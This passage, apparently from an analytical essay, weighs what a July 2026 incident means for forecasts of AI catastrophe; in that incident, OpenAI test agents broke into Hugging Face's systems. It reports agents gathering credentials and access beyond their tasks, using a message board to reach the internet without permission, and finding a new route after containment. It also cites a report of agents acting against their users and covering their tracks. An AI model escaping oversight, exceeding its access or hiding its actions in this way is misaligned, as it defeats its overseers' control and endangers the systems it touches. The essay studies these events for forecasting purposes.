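The worried group gave this event a 30% chance and the sceptics gave it 5%, so a yes would also favour the worried group's picture of how AI would behave by 2030, with a likelihood ratio of 6. That is substantial, but participants spent only about ten minutes on the question, and the groups may do differently on other questions. A yes would support the worried group's short-term expectations more than its forecast for 2100, because the break-in tested only some of the sceptics' reasons for their low estimates.

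### Predicted behaviour or a faulty test

People worried about AI can say that the incident is what they predicted, because it looks like instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might help the whole group. Worried people can also point to a report METR had published in May 2026. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR information for the report.

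Sceptics can answer that OpenAI's test made trouble likely. OpenAI asked models to break into software, gave some of them impossible tasks, and switched off safeguards to measure their full abilities. It said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents also got in each other's way and wasted days on a false assumption, which makes them seem less capable of outmanoeuvring humanity.

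The lack of malice is only weakly reassuring, because the case for danger doesn't depend on malice. The faults in the test are a better reason for reassurance, since an agent with a solvable task and normal safeguards might never have looked for a way out. But developers will probably keep giving AI systems impossible tasks, often without realising it, so some of the conditions that led to the break-in can also arise outside a laboratory.

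Sceptics are less convincing when they add that people found the fault and corrected it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, staff responding to an alert traced unusual activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. OpenAI closed some of the gaps on July 5 and 6 and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate and get online.

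Still, people did stop the tests before anything irreversible happened. In the 2023 study, one sceptic argued that if all three dangerous abilities were discovered, people would probably strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI responded to the break-in much as this sceptic expected, delaying some training, tightening the isolation of its tests and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. CyberScoop reports that the company concluded the failure was as much about alignment as security. If so, better isolation alone will not solve the problem. Announcing new safeguards also does not show that they work.

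### How one event can support both sides

Both readings can be reasonable because one is based on the break-in and the other on its containment, as with the contained breakdown in the nuclear power experiment. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| | If the danger is real | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried reader: such a break-in happens | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Worried reader: people then contain it | 90% | 90% | 1 |
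| Sceptical reader: such a break-in happens | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Sceptical reader: people then contain it | 75% | 90% | 0.83 |

The worried reader thinks people would have contained agents this limited whether or not AI is dangerous, so they update only on the break-in and move from even odds to 60%. The sceptical reader thinks careless testing would have led to a break-in either way, so they update only on the containment and move from even odds to about 45%. Someone who accepts both of these updates multiplies even odds by 1.5 for the break-in and by 0.83 for the containment, which gives odds of 1.25 and a credence of about 56%.

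All three results fall within the Harvard survey's answer "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)". A person could take the incident seriously, correctly revise their probability up or down, and still give the same answer.

A ratio of 1.5 is fairly large for the July incident. In the 2023 study, a worried participant expected to raise their estimate from 22.9% to 30.5% if evaluators found all three dangerous abilities, which implies a ratio of about 1.5 for stronger evidence than the July incident provided. A sceptic expected the same discovery to raise their estimate from 0.2% to only 0.22%, a ratio of 1.1. The discovery would have widened the gap between these two from about 23 to 30 percentage points, though other participants expected to move much further.

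Many incidents could add up to a large change if they were independent. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, 14 independent incidents would raise a sceptic's probability from 0.12% to over 20%. The same calculation for METR's 44 incidents gives a combined ratio of about 56 million, enough to convince almost anyone, but this is far too high because those incidents are not independent. Similar companies trained similar systems in similar ways, so the same weakness probably explains many of the cases. METR was also looking for misbehaviour, and a list of incidents does not show how many tasks the agents completed without any.

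The 1,200 agents in the July incident amount to far fewer than 1,200 separate observations, because most of the activity came from a single model and the agents copied one another's methods and goals. A new incident is better evidence when it involves a different training method or happens under normal safeguards, because the explanation for earlier incidents may not apply to it.

### What people said afterwards

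Hinton's public estimate was still 10–20% in September 2026, two months after the break-in, but he could have changed his mind substantially without leaving that range. Moving from 10% to 20% requires a likelihood ratio of 2.25, which is more than the July incident plausibly justifies. Sceptics may also have revised their estimates without saying so. Someone who went from 0.1% to 0.15% would have responded to a ratio of 1.5 and would probably see no reason to announce it.

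Hubinger's estimate also dates from September 2026, but a single figure cannot show whether the events of the summer had changed his mind.

One of the investigators of the July incident wrote a personal post about it for the blog Planned Obsolescence, including a section on what had surprised them. Surprise from someone who studies AI misbehaviour suggests that the incident went beyond what even well-informed people expected. But a person can be surprised by how agents behaved and still raise their probability of an existential catastrophe only slightly, if at all.

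The post's subtitle calls the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". If there may be no more warnings before a disaster, future quiet years should reassure people less. Suppose a person thinks a visible incident next year has a 40% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it is not. A quiet year then has a likelihood ratio of 60/70 and lowers their probability of danger from 50% to 46%. If they decide that dangerous systems will hide their behaviour better, they might lower the 40% to 30%. A quiet year would then leave them at 50%, but under the averaging rule, another incident would too.

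Prominent individuals are a poor guide to how informed people in general reacted, because those who changed their minds have more to announce. The LEAP panel is a better guide. Its ninth survey closed a month before the break-in, so the panel's later answers can be compared with it. It would be harder to tell how much of any change came from the break-in, because Anthropic's disclosure and Coxon's resignation followed within about two months.
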